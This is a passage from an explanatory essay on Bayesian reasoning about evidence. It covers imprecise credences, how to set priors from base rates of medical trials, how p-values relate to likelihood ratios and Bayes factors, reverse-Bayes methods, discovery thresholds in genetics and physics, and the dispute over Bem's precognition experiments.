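For the coin, Vallinder proves that cutting off the ends is not enough, because some members can be so stubborn that the original range never shrinks. Suppose every member starts with a credence in heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and 1,000 tosses then produce 500 heads. A member who started at 0.89, and was as sure of it as if he had already seen a million tosses, will still be at almost exactly 0.89. But if no member's starting view counts for more than two imaginary tosses, they all finish between 0.499 and 0.501, even if they started anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

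Other philosophers have proposed more general solutions to belief inertia. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it, and *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2022) tries to solve it with constraints on the committee as a whole. Vallinder's general objection is that excluding stubborn members goes beyond the evidence, which Joyce wanted to avoid. This is a serious objection to Joyce, but not to someone who already accepts that judgements of plausibility are unavoidable.

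### What a single number leaves out

The best defence of imprecise credences is that a single number does not show how much evidence is behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for both, but we know far more about the fair coin. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight. A range of credences can show the difference, because it can narrow to exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and stay wide for the other.

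A range of credences also explains how it can be reasonable to refuse to bet on the unknown coin at any odds, whereas a person with a single credence must find at least one side of every bet acceptable.

Defenders of single numbers reply that weight is reflected in how easily a credence changes. If every bias is equally probable beforehand, then by the rule of succession one head should raise the credence for the next toss from 0.5 to 0.67. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, another head raises it only to 0.505. This captures the difference in weight, but the encyclopedia points out that it does not justify preferring to bet on the fair coin.

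But refusing to bet can cost money. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on the unknown coin, one after the other. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5, but someone whose credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1 may refuse each of them. The philosopher Adam Elga used a case like this to argue against imprecise credences. Some defenders have answered with decision rules that forbid refusing both bets. Others say that a person who lacks evidence cannot compare the options, and that a good theory should reflect this.

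### Four hard cases

It is right to suspend judgement about the bias of an unknown coin, because nothing we know favours a bias towards heads over an equal bias towards tails, and a few tosses would start to provide evidence. This symmetry also justifies a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads, as long as one is ready to change it quickly. The figure follows from the symmetry, so it does not depend on an arbitrary list of possibilities.

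There is no such symmetry for the new migraine pill. If most drugs that act on the same target relieve migraine, the pill is more likely than not to work, even before anyone has taken it. It may still be sensible to put off a final verdict, especially if results from a large trial are due soon. A doctor can think the pill probably works and still wait for the trial, just as the patient with the skin spots can expect good news and still wait for the test.

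The case for suspending judgement is much weaker for a remedy with no active molecule. If it cured a disease, some well-tested chemistry would have to be wrong or incomplete, so the prior probability that it works should be very low, though not zero. Calling the question open because nobody has tested this particular product ignores the strongest evidence available. The evidence from chemistry is no weaker if a health agency calls the evidence "inadequate" because there are no good trials.

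Researchers can still test such a remedy fairly. In *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, Flamini (2024) describes a detective who believes that a politician committed a murder, but does not assume that he is guilty or innocent when deciding how to investigate. She follows all the evidence and discovers that the politician's wife did it. In the same way, a researcher who expects a remedy to fail can design a trial that could prove her wrong.

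The case for suspension is strongest when equally qualified experts have studied the same evidence and disagree. If one expert gives a treatment a 20 per cent chance of working, another gives it 80 per cent, and a listener cannot tell which of them has reasoned better, the listener is in positive doubt, like Edmund in front of the shop window. Averaging the two figures gives 50 per cent, but neither expert thinks the chances are even. A range from 20 to 80 per cent represents their disagreement more accurately.

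The encyclopedia raises another problem with averaging, which is that it can lose something on which the experts agree. Suppose one expert gives each of two drugs a one-third chance of working, the other gives each a two-thirds chance, and both think that one drug's success would tell us nothing about the other's. If we average their probabilities, each drug has a one-half chance of working, but that rises to 5 in 9 if the other drug works, so the average no longer treats the two results as independent. This is reasonable, though, because the success of one drug would be a reason to trust the more optimistic expert about the other.

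Suspending judgement is right here only while the listener has no reason to trust one expert more than the other. Even if both have the same qualifications, the listener has a reason to take sides if only one expert's past predictions have usually come true, or if one expert's claim contradicts well-tested chemistry.

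## Where a prior probability comes from

A listener who trusts well-tested chemistry over an expert is already weighing prior plausibility. To do this step by step, the listener sets a rough prior from existing knowledge before looking at new evidence, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how strong that evidence must be.

A prior can be based on the record of similar claims, evidence about mechanisms, earlier studies of the claim itself, and expert judgement, any of which can mislead.

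### How often new treatments work

A base rate is the proportion of a group, called the reference class, that has a given property. Nobody has counted how many bracelets cure migraine, but researchers have studied large groups of medical trials.

*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the main result of each of 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which covers all of medicine, to estimate how large the treatments' true effects were. Each trial's estimate combines the true effect with chance error. Dividing every estimate by its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) gives the error part a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the divided estimates leaves the variance of the true effects, measured in standard errors. In one of the model's four components, for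 example, the divided estimates had a standard deviation of 1.74, so the true effects had a standard deviation of √(1.74² − 1), or 1.42.

Most of the true effects were small. A trial's power is its probability of getting a statistically significant result, usually one that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers plan for a power of 80 or 90 per cent, assuming that the treatment works as well as they hope. Given the treatments' true effects, the median power was 13 per cent, and only 12 per cent of trials had a power of at least 80 per cent. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) had put the median true effect at 0.84 standard errors. A trial planned for 90 per cent power assumes an effect of about 3.2 standard errors, nearly four times as large.

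These estimates would be too optimistic if researchers had left many disappointing trials unpublished. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025), a newer analysis of the same results, found signs of only limited publication bias, though allowing for it made the estimates much less precise.

These figures do not give the proportion of treatments that work. The model has no separate category for treatments with no effect, and it does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Anyone who wants a prior from it must first decide how much a treatment has to help to count as working.

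A simpler question is how often a new treatment beats the one doctors already use. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, looked for complete sets of trials registered at or before their start, so that failures could not be left out. They found four sets, with 743 publicly funded trials and 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better, and the success rate had stayed about the same for half a century.

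They think the nearly even split follows from the ethics of trials. Doctors should assign patients to treatments at random only if they are unsure which is better, so a trial should not include a treatment that already looks clearly superior or hopeless. The base rate of about one half therefore applies to treatments, mostly for cancer, that had already passed a good deal of scrutiny, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every untested remedy.

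The rate also depends on what counts as success. HealthDay summarised another study of cancer trials by Djulbegovic and colleagues, in which 30 per cent of trials had a statistically significant result and 80 per cent of those favoured the new treatment, so 24 per cent of all the trials significantly favoured the new treatment.

| What counts as success | How often new treatments succeed |
|---|---|
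| Any advantage over the established treatment, in the 743 publicly funded trials | Slightly more than half |
| The original researchers preferred the new cancer treatment | 41% |
| A statistically significant advantage for the new cancer treatment | 24% |
| A breakthrough in cancer treatment | 15% |

### How often psychologists' hypotheses are true

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated priors for psychology by working backwards from bets. Other researchers were about to repeat 44 studies from leading journals, and psychologists traded contracts on the results. Each contract paid $1 if the repeat succeeded, so a price of 55 cents implied a 55 per cent chance of success.

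Suppose a repeat would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis was true and 2.5 per cent of the time if it was false. Then a price of 55 cents implies that the probability of the hypothesis, given the original study, was

(0.55 − 0.025) ÷ (0.90 − 0.025) = 0.6

or odds of 3 to 2. If the original result had a likelihood ratio of 16, dividing by 16 gives the odds before that study, about 1 to 11, or a probability of 9 per cent.

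Dreber and colleagues used each study's own statistics to estimate a median prior of 8.8 per cent, with a range from 0.7 to 66 per cent. The median rose to 56 per cent after the original study. Even these priors may be too high, because the average price was 55 cents but only 16 of the 41 completed repeats (39 per cent) succeeded. But leading journals tend to publish surprising findings, so hypotheses in psychology as a whole may have higher priors. Thompson and Radell's readers gave telepathic dieting a 48 per cent chance of working before they saw any result, more than five times the median for hypotheses that professional psychologists had thought worth testing.

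*The Certainty Bound* (2026) suggests several priors, which are illustrative, not measured. They are about 30 per cent for treatments with promising results from phase II trials (fairly small early tests in patients), 5 to 15 per cent for exploratory social psychology, and 1 in 100,000 for genome-wide scans, which check huge numbers of genetic variants for links to a disease. The differences make sense because a phase II trial weeds out many failures, while a scan tests nearly everything.

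### Unknown mechanisms and contradicted ones

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. A doctor in 1900 still had no reason to think aspirin's effects implausible. Each tablet contained plenty of an active chemical, related compounds already relieved pain and fever, and no law of chemistry or biology implied that it would fail.

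The neurologist Steven Novella separates three kinds of treatment in a post on Science-Based Medicine, a website that urges doctors to read trials in light of basic science. Some treatments have a known mechanism that should help, such as beta blockers for conditions in which the body produces too much adrenaline. Others have an unknown mechanism, and he considers their plausibility neutral. He says that if good trials had shown that antibiotics cured stomach ulcers before anyone knew that bacteria could cause ulcers, doctors should have used the antibiotics and then looked for the reason. The third kind conflicts with basic laws of science, and Novella puts homeopathy in this group.

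Not knowing the mechanism is usually weak evidence against a claim. Suppose that 40 per cent of drugs that work had no known mechanism when researchers first tested them, compared with 80 per cent of drugs that don't work. The lack of a known mechanism would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would lower a 20 per cent prior that a drug works to about 11 per cent.

A conflict with a law of nature can have a much larger effect, because it puts a ceiling on the prior. If a remedy can work only if some law is false, then

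P(the remedy works) ≤ P(the law is false)

If there is one chance in a million that the law is false, the remedy has at most one chance in a million of working, however many other remedies have succeeded.

But the remedy might work in a way that the law does not rule out. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a critic has overlooked such a way, and that the remedy would then have a 1 in 10 chance of working. This adds 1 in 10,000 to the prior, which is 100 times the chance that the law itself is false. A critic who defends a prior of one in a million must therefore be very sure that the law rules out the remedy, as well as that the law is true.

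A convincing mechanism can mislead in the other direction. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress them. A large trial then found that two of these drugs made patients more likely to die. A known mechanism can justify a fairly high prior, but only patients' results can show whether a treatment does more good than harm.

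### Earlier studies and expert judgement

Good earlier evidence gives a claim a higher prior, but early evidence is often unreliable. Dreber and colleagues cite an industrial laboratory that could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark findings from preclinical cancer research, which comes before trials in patients. The claim that a cancer drug works may therefore still have a low prior after one exciting laboratory result.

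Earlier studies often leave the question open. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 reviews, 58 per cent of which found too little evidence to support or reject at least one treatment.

Experts can combine scattered evidence that nobody has put into a formula. Pigliucci and Boudry, who want to base priors on expert consensus, admit that fully objective priors exist for only a few problems, such as estimating how common certain genes are. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that if the experts have no view, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the new or interesting claim.

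How much experts know about untested claims is less clear. In Dreber and colleagues' study, the average answer in a survey of the traders correctly predicted 58 per cent of the repeats. Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert reduced this to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The market correctly predicted 71 per cent, perhaps because it rewarded people for being right. But in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses in new experiments, and neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. Expert forecasts may be more useful when there is already a study to criticise.

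When experts disagree, a prior should reflect their disagreement. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining expert opinions, gives an invented example of a cancer trial. One expert expects 30 per cent of patients to respond, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the other expects 42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10. Weighting the two equally produces a prior centred on 36 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 11. This is larger than either expert's standard deviation because it includes the disagreement between them as well as their individual uncertainty.

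### A prior for the bracelet

Cancer treatments had a statistically significant advantage in 24 per cent of trials, which gives odds of about 1 to 3. That is a generous prior for the migraine bracelet, which hasn't shown enough promise to be tested in a trial. The ratios in the table are rough judgements of how much less common each feature is among treatments that work than among those that don't.

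| What we take into account | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the bracelet works |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for new treatments in cancer trials | | 1 to 3 |
| It has not passed the laboratory and early patient tests that usually come first | 1/10 | 1 to 30 |
| What we know about metal and nerves gives it no likely way to work | 1/10 | 1 to 300 |
| Similar bracelets have failed for other complaints | 1/3 | 1 to 900 |

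The result is close to the odds of a thousand to one against that we have been using. Starting from this result, reaching 90 per cent confidence would take a likelihood ratio of 8,100.

The new migraine pill needs far less evidence. Suppose researchers have tested eight drugs that act on the same target, and six of them relieve migraine. The rule of succession gives the next one a 7/10 probability of relieving migraine, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 would be enough for 90 per cent confidence.

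The bracelet's figure is imprecise. If all three ratios were three times closer to 1, the prior odds would be about 1 to 33. If they were all three times further from 1, the odds would be about 1 to 24,000. Even the most favourable of these estimates gives the bracelet only a 3 per cent chance.

### Are priors too subjective?

*In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), Novella's post for the New England Skeptical Society, answers an objection the bracelet's seller could raise, that these numbers merely express a critic's opinion. Novella says that scientists cannot avoid judgement, since they also have to decide how serious a study's flaws are and how much evidence is enough. Someone who comes home with a dented car that has a little blood and some brown hair on it can easily persuade the family that they hit a deer, but not that they hit Bigfoot. Novella adds that priors are clearest at the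 extremes and harder to judge towards the middle.

He is right that the extremes are easier to recognise, but they are no easier to quantify. People may agree that the bracelet is very unlikely to work and still disagree about whether its chances are 1 in 33 or 1 in 24,000. It is best to calculate the result for several priors. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with sceptical, optimistic and pessimistic priors, and trusting the conclusion if it stays the same. In another post on Science-Based Medicine, Kimball Atwood suggests trying odds against implausible treatments that range from 8:1 to 99,999:1.

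| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from 1 to 33 | Starting from 1 to 900 | Starting from 1 to 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 53% | 4% |
| 1 million | 99.997% | 99.9% | 98% |

All three people should still think the bracelet probably doesn't work if the ratio is 10, and should accept that it does if the ratio is a million. The choice of prior matters most in the middle row, where the evidence has not settled the question. Shared evidence brings people to the same conclusion only if they agree about its likelihood ratio, which the two readers of the telepathy experiment did not.

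### Choosing the reference class

A harder problem is that every treatment belongs to many classes. The company might call the bracelet a medical device, while a critic might call it a miracle cure sold before testing, and these classes surely have different success rates.

Even careful researchers get different answers from different classes. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) covers only the placebo-controlled phase 3 trials in the Cochrane database, the large late trials that usually follow promising results in patients. The distribution of effects it reports implies a median power of about 45 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the whole database. Results also differ by sponsor. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe an earlier study in which new treatments came out ahead in 56 per cent of published trials with government or non-profit sponsors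 and 74 per cent of those with commercial sponsors. Companies may choose better treatments to test, or their trials may be more biased.

A narrow class fits the treatment better but usually contains fewer cases. A sensible compromise is to choose the narrowest class with a reasonable number of cases, defined by features likely to affect success, and then adjust for what it leaves out. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn suggest treating the broad base rate as a lower bound on a treatment's chance of success if other information about it is encouraging, and as an upper bound if that information is discouraging. The bracelet's chance should therefore be below 24 per cent, even if one rejects the other numbers in the calculation.

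### Changing a prior after seeing the evidence

A reader wrote to Novella that a sceptic could wait for the evidence and then choose a prior just low enough to dismiss it. Novella replied that science should be open and that the biases of many scientists tend to cancel out. This is only a partial answer, because scientists in the same field may share a bias. A stronger safeguard is to publish the prior before the results, along with the likelihood ratio that would change the sceptic's mind. If a sceptic has published odds of 1 to 900, readers can see if they drop to one in a billion after a good trial succeeds.

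Sometimes, though, people have good reasons to change a prior. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), the astronomer Jason Wright says he once thought it extremely unlikely that another technological species had lived on Earth before humans, because it would have left obvious traces. After reading work by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank, he realised that the traces might not be obvious. He still thinks the idea improbable, but no longer gives it a prior close to zero. He changed his prior because the missing traces were weaker evidence against the idea than he had supposed, not because he had learned anything new in its favour.

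Wright thinks surprising cases are useful because they prompt astronomers to re-examine their priors. When the interstellar object 'Oumuamua passed through the solar system, its odd features led some astronomers to suggest that aliens had made it. Planetary scientists soon showed it could be natural. A case like this might still reveal that astronomers had dismissed alien technology for bad reasons. Wright distinguishes the claim that a prior is too low from the claim that the posterior is close to 1. A surprising object can support the first claim without coming anywhere near establishing the second.

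### Counting the same evidence twice

If 'Oumuamua's strangeness has already been used to raise the prior for alien technology, counting it again as new evidence would be a mistake. The same mistake can happen with a trial. If the bracelet starts at odds of 1 to 900, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 1 to 90, or a probability of about 1 per cent. Someone who uses that result to set a higher prior and then applies the ratio of 10 again will end up at 10 per cent.

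Critics can make this mistake too. Atwood lists who paid for the research and the investigators' histories among the things that should affect a prior. An investigator's record of fraud makes a false positive more likely, so it should lower the likelihood ratio of that investigator's trial. Lowering the prior as well would count that record against the treatment twice.

The bracelet calculation may contain a subtler case. If similar bracelets failed because metal bands have no effect on nerves, their failure and the lack of a likely mechanism are partly the same evidence. Someone who thinks they overlap completely should drop the last ratio of 1/3, which leaves odds of 1 to 300 and cuts the likelihood ratio needed for 90 per cent confidence from 8,100 to 2,700.

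## How far one positive study should move belief

The bracelet calculations assumed a trial with a likelihood ratio of 10, but published trials seldom report likelihood ratios. They usually report a p-value, and many readers wrongly take p = 0.05 to mean a 5 per cent chance that the finding is false. If they were right, nobody would need a prior, since the trial alone would show how probable the claim is.

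### What a p-value measures

The null hypothesis is that a treatment makes no difference. Goodman (1999), in *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics*, defines the p-value as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a trial of a bracelet gives p = 0.05, a useless bracelet would do at least as well in one trial out of 20. The calculation assumes that the bracelet is useless, so it cannot also give the probability that the bracelet is useless. When Goodman showed the academic doctors he taught a surprising result with p = 0.05, most of them wrongly said there was at least a 95 per cent chance that the effect was real.

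A p-value also depends on results that nobody observed. In a puzzle Goodman uses, six patients try treatments A and B. The first five do better on A and the sixth does better on B. If the researcher had always planned to test six patients, the p-value is the chance that five or six patients do better on A, which is 7/64, or 0.11. If the plan was to stop at the first patient who did better on B, with a maximum of six, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the second plan gives a statistically significant result, although the patients and outcomes are identical. The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans.

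### The share of positive results that are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. If their studies have 80 per cent power, 80 of the true claims will get a positive result. If each false claim has a 5 per cent chance of passing, 45 of the 900 false ones will pass too. That makes 125 positive results, of which 80, or 64 per cent, are correct. In general, with a prior of π, power of 1 − β and a false-positive rate of α,

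share of positive results that are true = π(1 − β) ÷ [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

Ioannidis (2005) made this formula famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that it is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of (1 − β)/α. For the studies just described, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16.

Ioannidis then added bias. He wrote *u* for the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, perhaps because they dropped patients whose results didn't fit or changed the outcome they measured. A study of a true claim is now reported as positive with probability 1 − β + *u*β, and a study of a false one with probability α + *u*(1 − α). With 80 per cent power and 10 per cent bias, these probabilities are 82 and 14.5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7.

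The table gives the probability that a claim is true after one positive study. Its last column uses 13 per cent power, the median that van Zwet and colleagues estimated for medical trials.

| Prior | 80% power, no bias | 80% power, 10% bias | 13% power, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A positive result is therefore fairly trustworthy if the treatment had an even chance of working to begin with, but for a claim like the bracelet's it is nearly always a false alarm, even if the study was well designed and honest.

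Ioannidis concluded that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to his article, agreed that many are, but called his proof circular. In his examples, positive findings were more likely than not to be true only in the kinds of study to which he had given a prior probability of at least 50 per cent. They also objected that he treated a result with p = 0.001 as no stronger than one that barely reached 0.05, and that even his "minimal" bias of 10 per cent greatly weakened the evidence from every study.

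Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formula works for any p-value. But his bias term caps the likelihood ratio at 1/*u*, just as the risk of fraud capped it for the bracelet trial. With 10 per cent bias, the cap is 10, so one positive study could not raise a claim with a 0.1 per cent prior above 1 per cent. A fixed cap makes sense for invented data but is too severe for milder kinds of bias, because dropping a few patients can turn p = 0.08 into p = 0.04 much more easily than into p = 0.0001.

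The two sides also disagreed about popular research topics, where Ioannidis thought findings were less likely to be true. If ten teams independently test a false claim, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a positive result. A reader who learns only that at least one team got a positive result therefore has evidence with a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5. Goodman and Greenland replied, also correctly, that extra teams do not make any single study weaker. The problem arises when the other nine results go unpublished.

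Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication quickly raises the share of findings that are true. With 80 per cent power and no bias, a claim's probability of being true rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.6 per cent after one positive study, 20 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. They also cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

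### The most that a p-value can support

The ratio of 16 applies if you know only that a result was significant. The exact p-value gives you a better estimate, and if it is 0.05, the evidence is much weaker, because 0.05 is the weakest result that counts as significant and the category also includes p-values as small as one in a billion.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, consider a long series of drug tests. A useless drug produces a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 one time in 100. A drug that works produces a p-value in that range at most 3.7 times in 100, because if its effect is large the p-value will usually be far smaller. So if half the drugs tested have a negligible effect, at least 23 per cent of those with p-values near 0.05 are ineffective, and typically close to 50 per cent are.

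They also derived a simple upper limit on the Bayes factor. If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values from 0 to 1 are equally probable, so their probability density is 1. If the treatment works, small p-values are more common. One way to represent this is with the density *kp*ᵏ⁻¹, where a value of *k* closer to 0 piles up more results near *p* = 0. The Bayes factor is then also *kp*ᵏ⁻¹. It is largest when *k* = −1/ln *p*, which gives

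largest Bayes factor = 1 ÷ (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*), for *p* below 1/*e*, or about 0.37

The next table applies this limit to the same three priors.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | From a 50% prior | From a 10% prior | From a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 89% | 47% | 0.8% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 93% | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 98% | 86% | 5% |

These are best cases, so after a trial with p = 0.001, a sceptic who had given the bracelet one chance in 1,000 of working should still be at least 95 per cent sure that it does not. Even odds would be possible only with a p-value of about 0.00004 or lower.

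The limit depends on its assumptions. If a theory predicted the observed effect exactly, including its direction, p = 0.05 could give a Bayes factor of 6.8, but few theories in medicine are so precise. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses a different Bayes factor and puts the risk that a finding with p = 0.005 is false at 3.4 per cent for a prior of one half and 24 per cent for a prior of 0.1. These risks imply a Bayes factor of about 28, twice the figure in the table. For a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the difference hardly matters, since a factor of 28 still leaves its probability below 3 per cent.

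Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, analyse a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. It combined two vaccines that had each failed on their own, so many scientists thought it unlikely to work. Of about 8,200 people in each group, 51 became infected after the vaccine and 74 after a placebo, giving a p-value of 0.02. Using the effects that the trial's planners had expected, Bayarri and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor of 4, and no assumption about the size of the effect can raise it above 8.35. With a Bayes factor of 4, a reader who had given the vaccine a 10 per cent chance of working should have raised that to about 31 per cent. Many people would instead read the p-value as odds of 50 to 1 that the vaccine worked.

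*Three Recommendations for Improving the Use of p-Values* (Benjamin and Berger, 2019) proposes calling a new discovery significant only if its p-value is below 0.005, and "suggestive" if it is between 0.005 and 0.05. This would be a sensible change for ordinary hypotheses. It would do little to guard against false claims of miracle cures, because any single threshold sets the same standard for a healing bracelet as for a migraine pill.

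### Working backwards from the result

People who cannot agree on a prior can turn Bayes' rule around and ask what prior a result would need in order to be convincing. Statisticians call this a reverse-Bayes method:

prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted ÷ likelihood ratio

In 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good worked backwards from the evidence that would convince someone of extrasensory perception to the prior odds that person must hold. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) retells his thought experiment, in which someone tries to guess a series of random digits from 0 to 9. If extrasensory perception would guarantee success, each correct guess has a likelihood ratio of 10, and 20 in a row have a ratio of 10²⁰. A sceptic who admits that 20 correct guesses would be convincing has therefore accepted prior odds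 above 1 to 10²⁰. An enthusiast who would be convinced by three must be able to defend prior odds above 1 to 1,000.

People often read p = 0.05 as a 5 per cent chance that the finding is false. By the same method, and under the assumptions of Sellke and colleagues, that reading would be correct only if the effect was at least 89 per cent probable before the study. Few researchers would test a claim they were already so sure of.

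Matthews extended the idea to the size of an effect. His method starts with a sceptic who expects an effect close to zero, and calculates how narrow that expectation must be for the new result to leave "no effect" just within the range of believable values. If a study's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from *L* to *U*, and both have the same sign, the sceptic must have been 95 per cent sure that the effect lay between −*S* and *S*, where

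*S* = (*U* − *L*)² ÷ 4√(*UL*)

In the RECOVERY trial, patients with COVID-19 who received a corticosteroid had 41 per cent lower odds of dying than those who did not. On a logarithmic scale, the interval runs from −0.82 to −0.25, so *S* is 0.18. To remain unconvinced, a doctor would have needed good reason to think beforehand that such drugs were very unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than about 16 per cent. Other doctors can check that claim against earlier evidence, unlike a vague complaint that the result is "too good to be true".

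The point of reversing Bayes' rule is to work out what prior a conclusion requires and then ask whether anybody could defend that prior. Critics say this lets people cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the answer they want, and it would be cheating if they skipped the second step.

Some findings have no earlier evidence for or against them. Matthews suggests calling such a finding credible in its own right if it conflicts with the level of scepticism needed to dismiss it, which requires a p-value of 0.013 or less. Held's stricter version requires 0.0056 or less. These thresholds suit a new drug about which little is known, but not telepathy or the bracelet, because plenty of earlier evidence counts against those claims.

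### Thresholds in genetics and physics

Geneticists have used prior odds to set a significance threshold. Early searches for genes linked to diseases used p < 0.05, and few of the findings held up. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for each genetic variant and 50 per cent power, and wanted odds of 10 to 1 before claiming a discovery. That requires a likelihood ratio of a million, which gives a threshold of 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000, or p < 0.0000005. Bayarri and colleagues report that virtually all of the 21 links the consortium found have since replicated.

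Particle physicists demand about the same. By convention, they claim a discovery only if the result is at least five standard deviations, or "five sigma", from what known processes would produce. Chance alone would produce such a result no more than 3 times in 10 million. *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) gives several reasons for the rule. Many results at three or four sigma have disappeared when more data arrived. Physicists also look for bumps in many places, so chance is bound to produce one somewhere. And they may have underestimated the errors in their equipment. If these errors dominate and are twice as large as the team thinks, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, which chance produces about 20,000 times as often.

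Lyons's other reason is that physicists already take priors into account without saying so. He argues that they should do it openly, with a different threshold for each kind of claim. He suggests three sigma for producing top quarks in a way that established theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson, seven for a new family of particles, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. The OPERA result, at about six sigma, would have fallen short of that last threshold. But a higher threshold protects mainly against chance, and a large enough fault in a cable can push a result past any threshold.

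Even a result with a tiny p-value can be evidence *for* the null hypothesis. In an example from Lyons, known physics predicts 1 event and a new theory predicts 10. Observing 10 is a five-sigma result that strongly favours the new theory. The experiment then runs ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and physicists observe 31 events. This is also a five-sigma departure from known physics, but it is much further from the new theory's prediction, so the likelihood ratio favours known physics by about 100 million to 1. Neither theory fits the data well, so the physicists should look for a third explanation.

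### Bem's precognition experiments

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future* in one of his field's leading journals. It reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Most of the experiments reversed the order of events in a standard psychological experiment. In one, students saw a list of words, typed all they could remember, and only then practised some of the words, which a computer picked at random. They remembered more of the words they would later practise than of the words they would not.

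In the first and simplest experiment, 100 students saw pictures of two curtains on a screen and guessed on each trial which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the position at random after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.01). They did no better than chance with other pictures. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and the average effect was about 0.22 standard deviations.

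Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in the same issue that psychologists needed to change how they analysed data. They argued that Bem had explored his data and then presented the results as if he had planned every test. They also thought precognition deserved a tiny prior, and used 1 in 10²⁰ as an illustration. Someone with that prior would need to see Good's subject guess all 20 digits correctly to reach even odds. As Bayarri and colleagues show, a significant result at the 0.05 level could raise that probability to at most 2 in 10¹⁹.

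Their reanalysis did not depend on that figure. They calculated a Bayes factor for each of ten tests from the nine experiments. Only one gave substantial evidence for precognition (a factor above 3), three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave weak evidence either way.

Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied by objecting to a different prior, the one for how large the effect would be if precognition were real. Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a standard default that gives even odds that the effect is larger than one standard deviation, which would be huge for a psychology experiment. When a prior favours large effects, a small observed effect can count against precognition even if the effect is real. Bem, Utts and Johnson instead gave 90 per cent probability to effects smaller than half a standard deviation. With that prior, the nine experiments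 together had a Bayes factor of about 13,700 in favour of precognition.

They were right that the default poorly described what anyone expected. But their Bayes factor would not convince everybody either, since it would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 93 per cent but a prior of 1 in a million to only 1.4 per cent. Rouder and Morey, who also combined the experiments, obtained a Bayes factor of about 40 for the most favourable group. They called it noteworthy but far too small to overcome appropriate scepticism.

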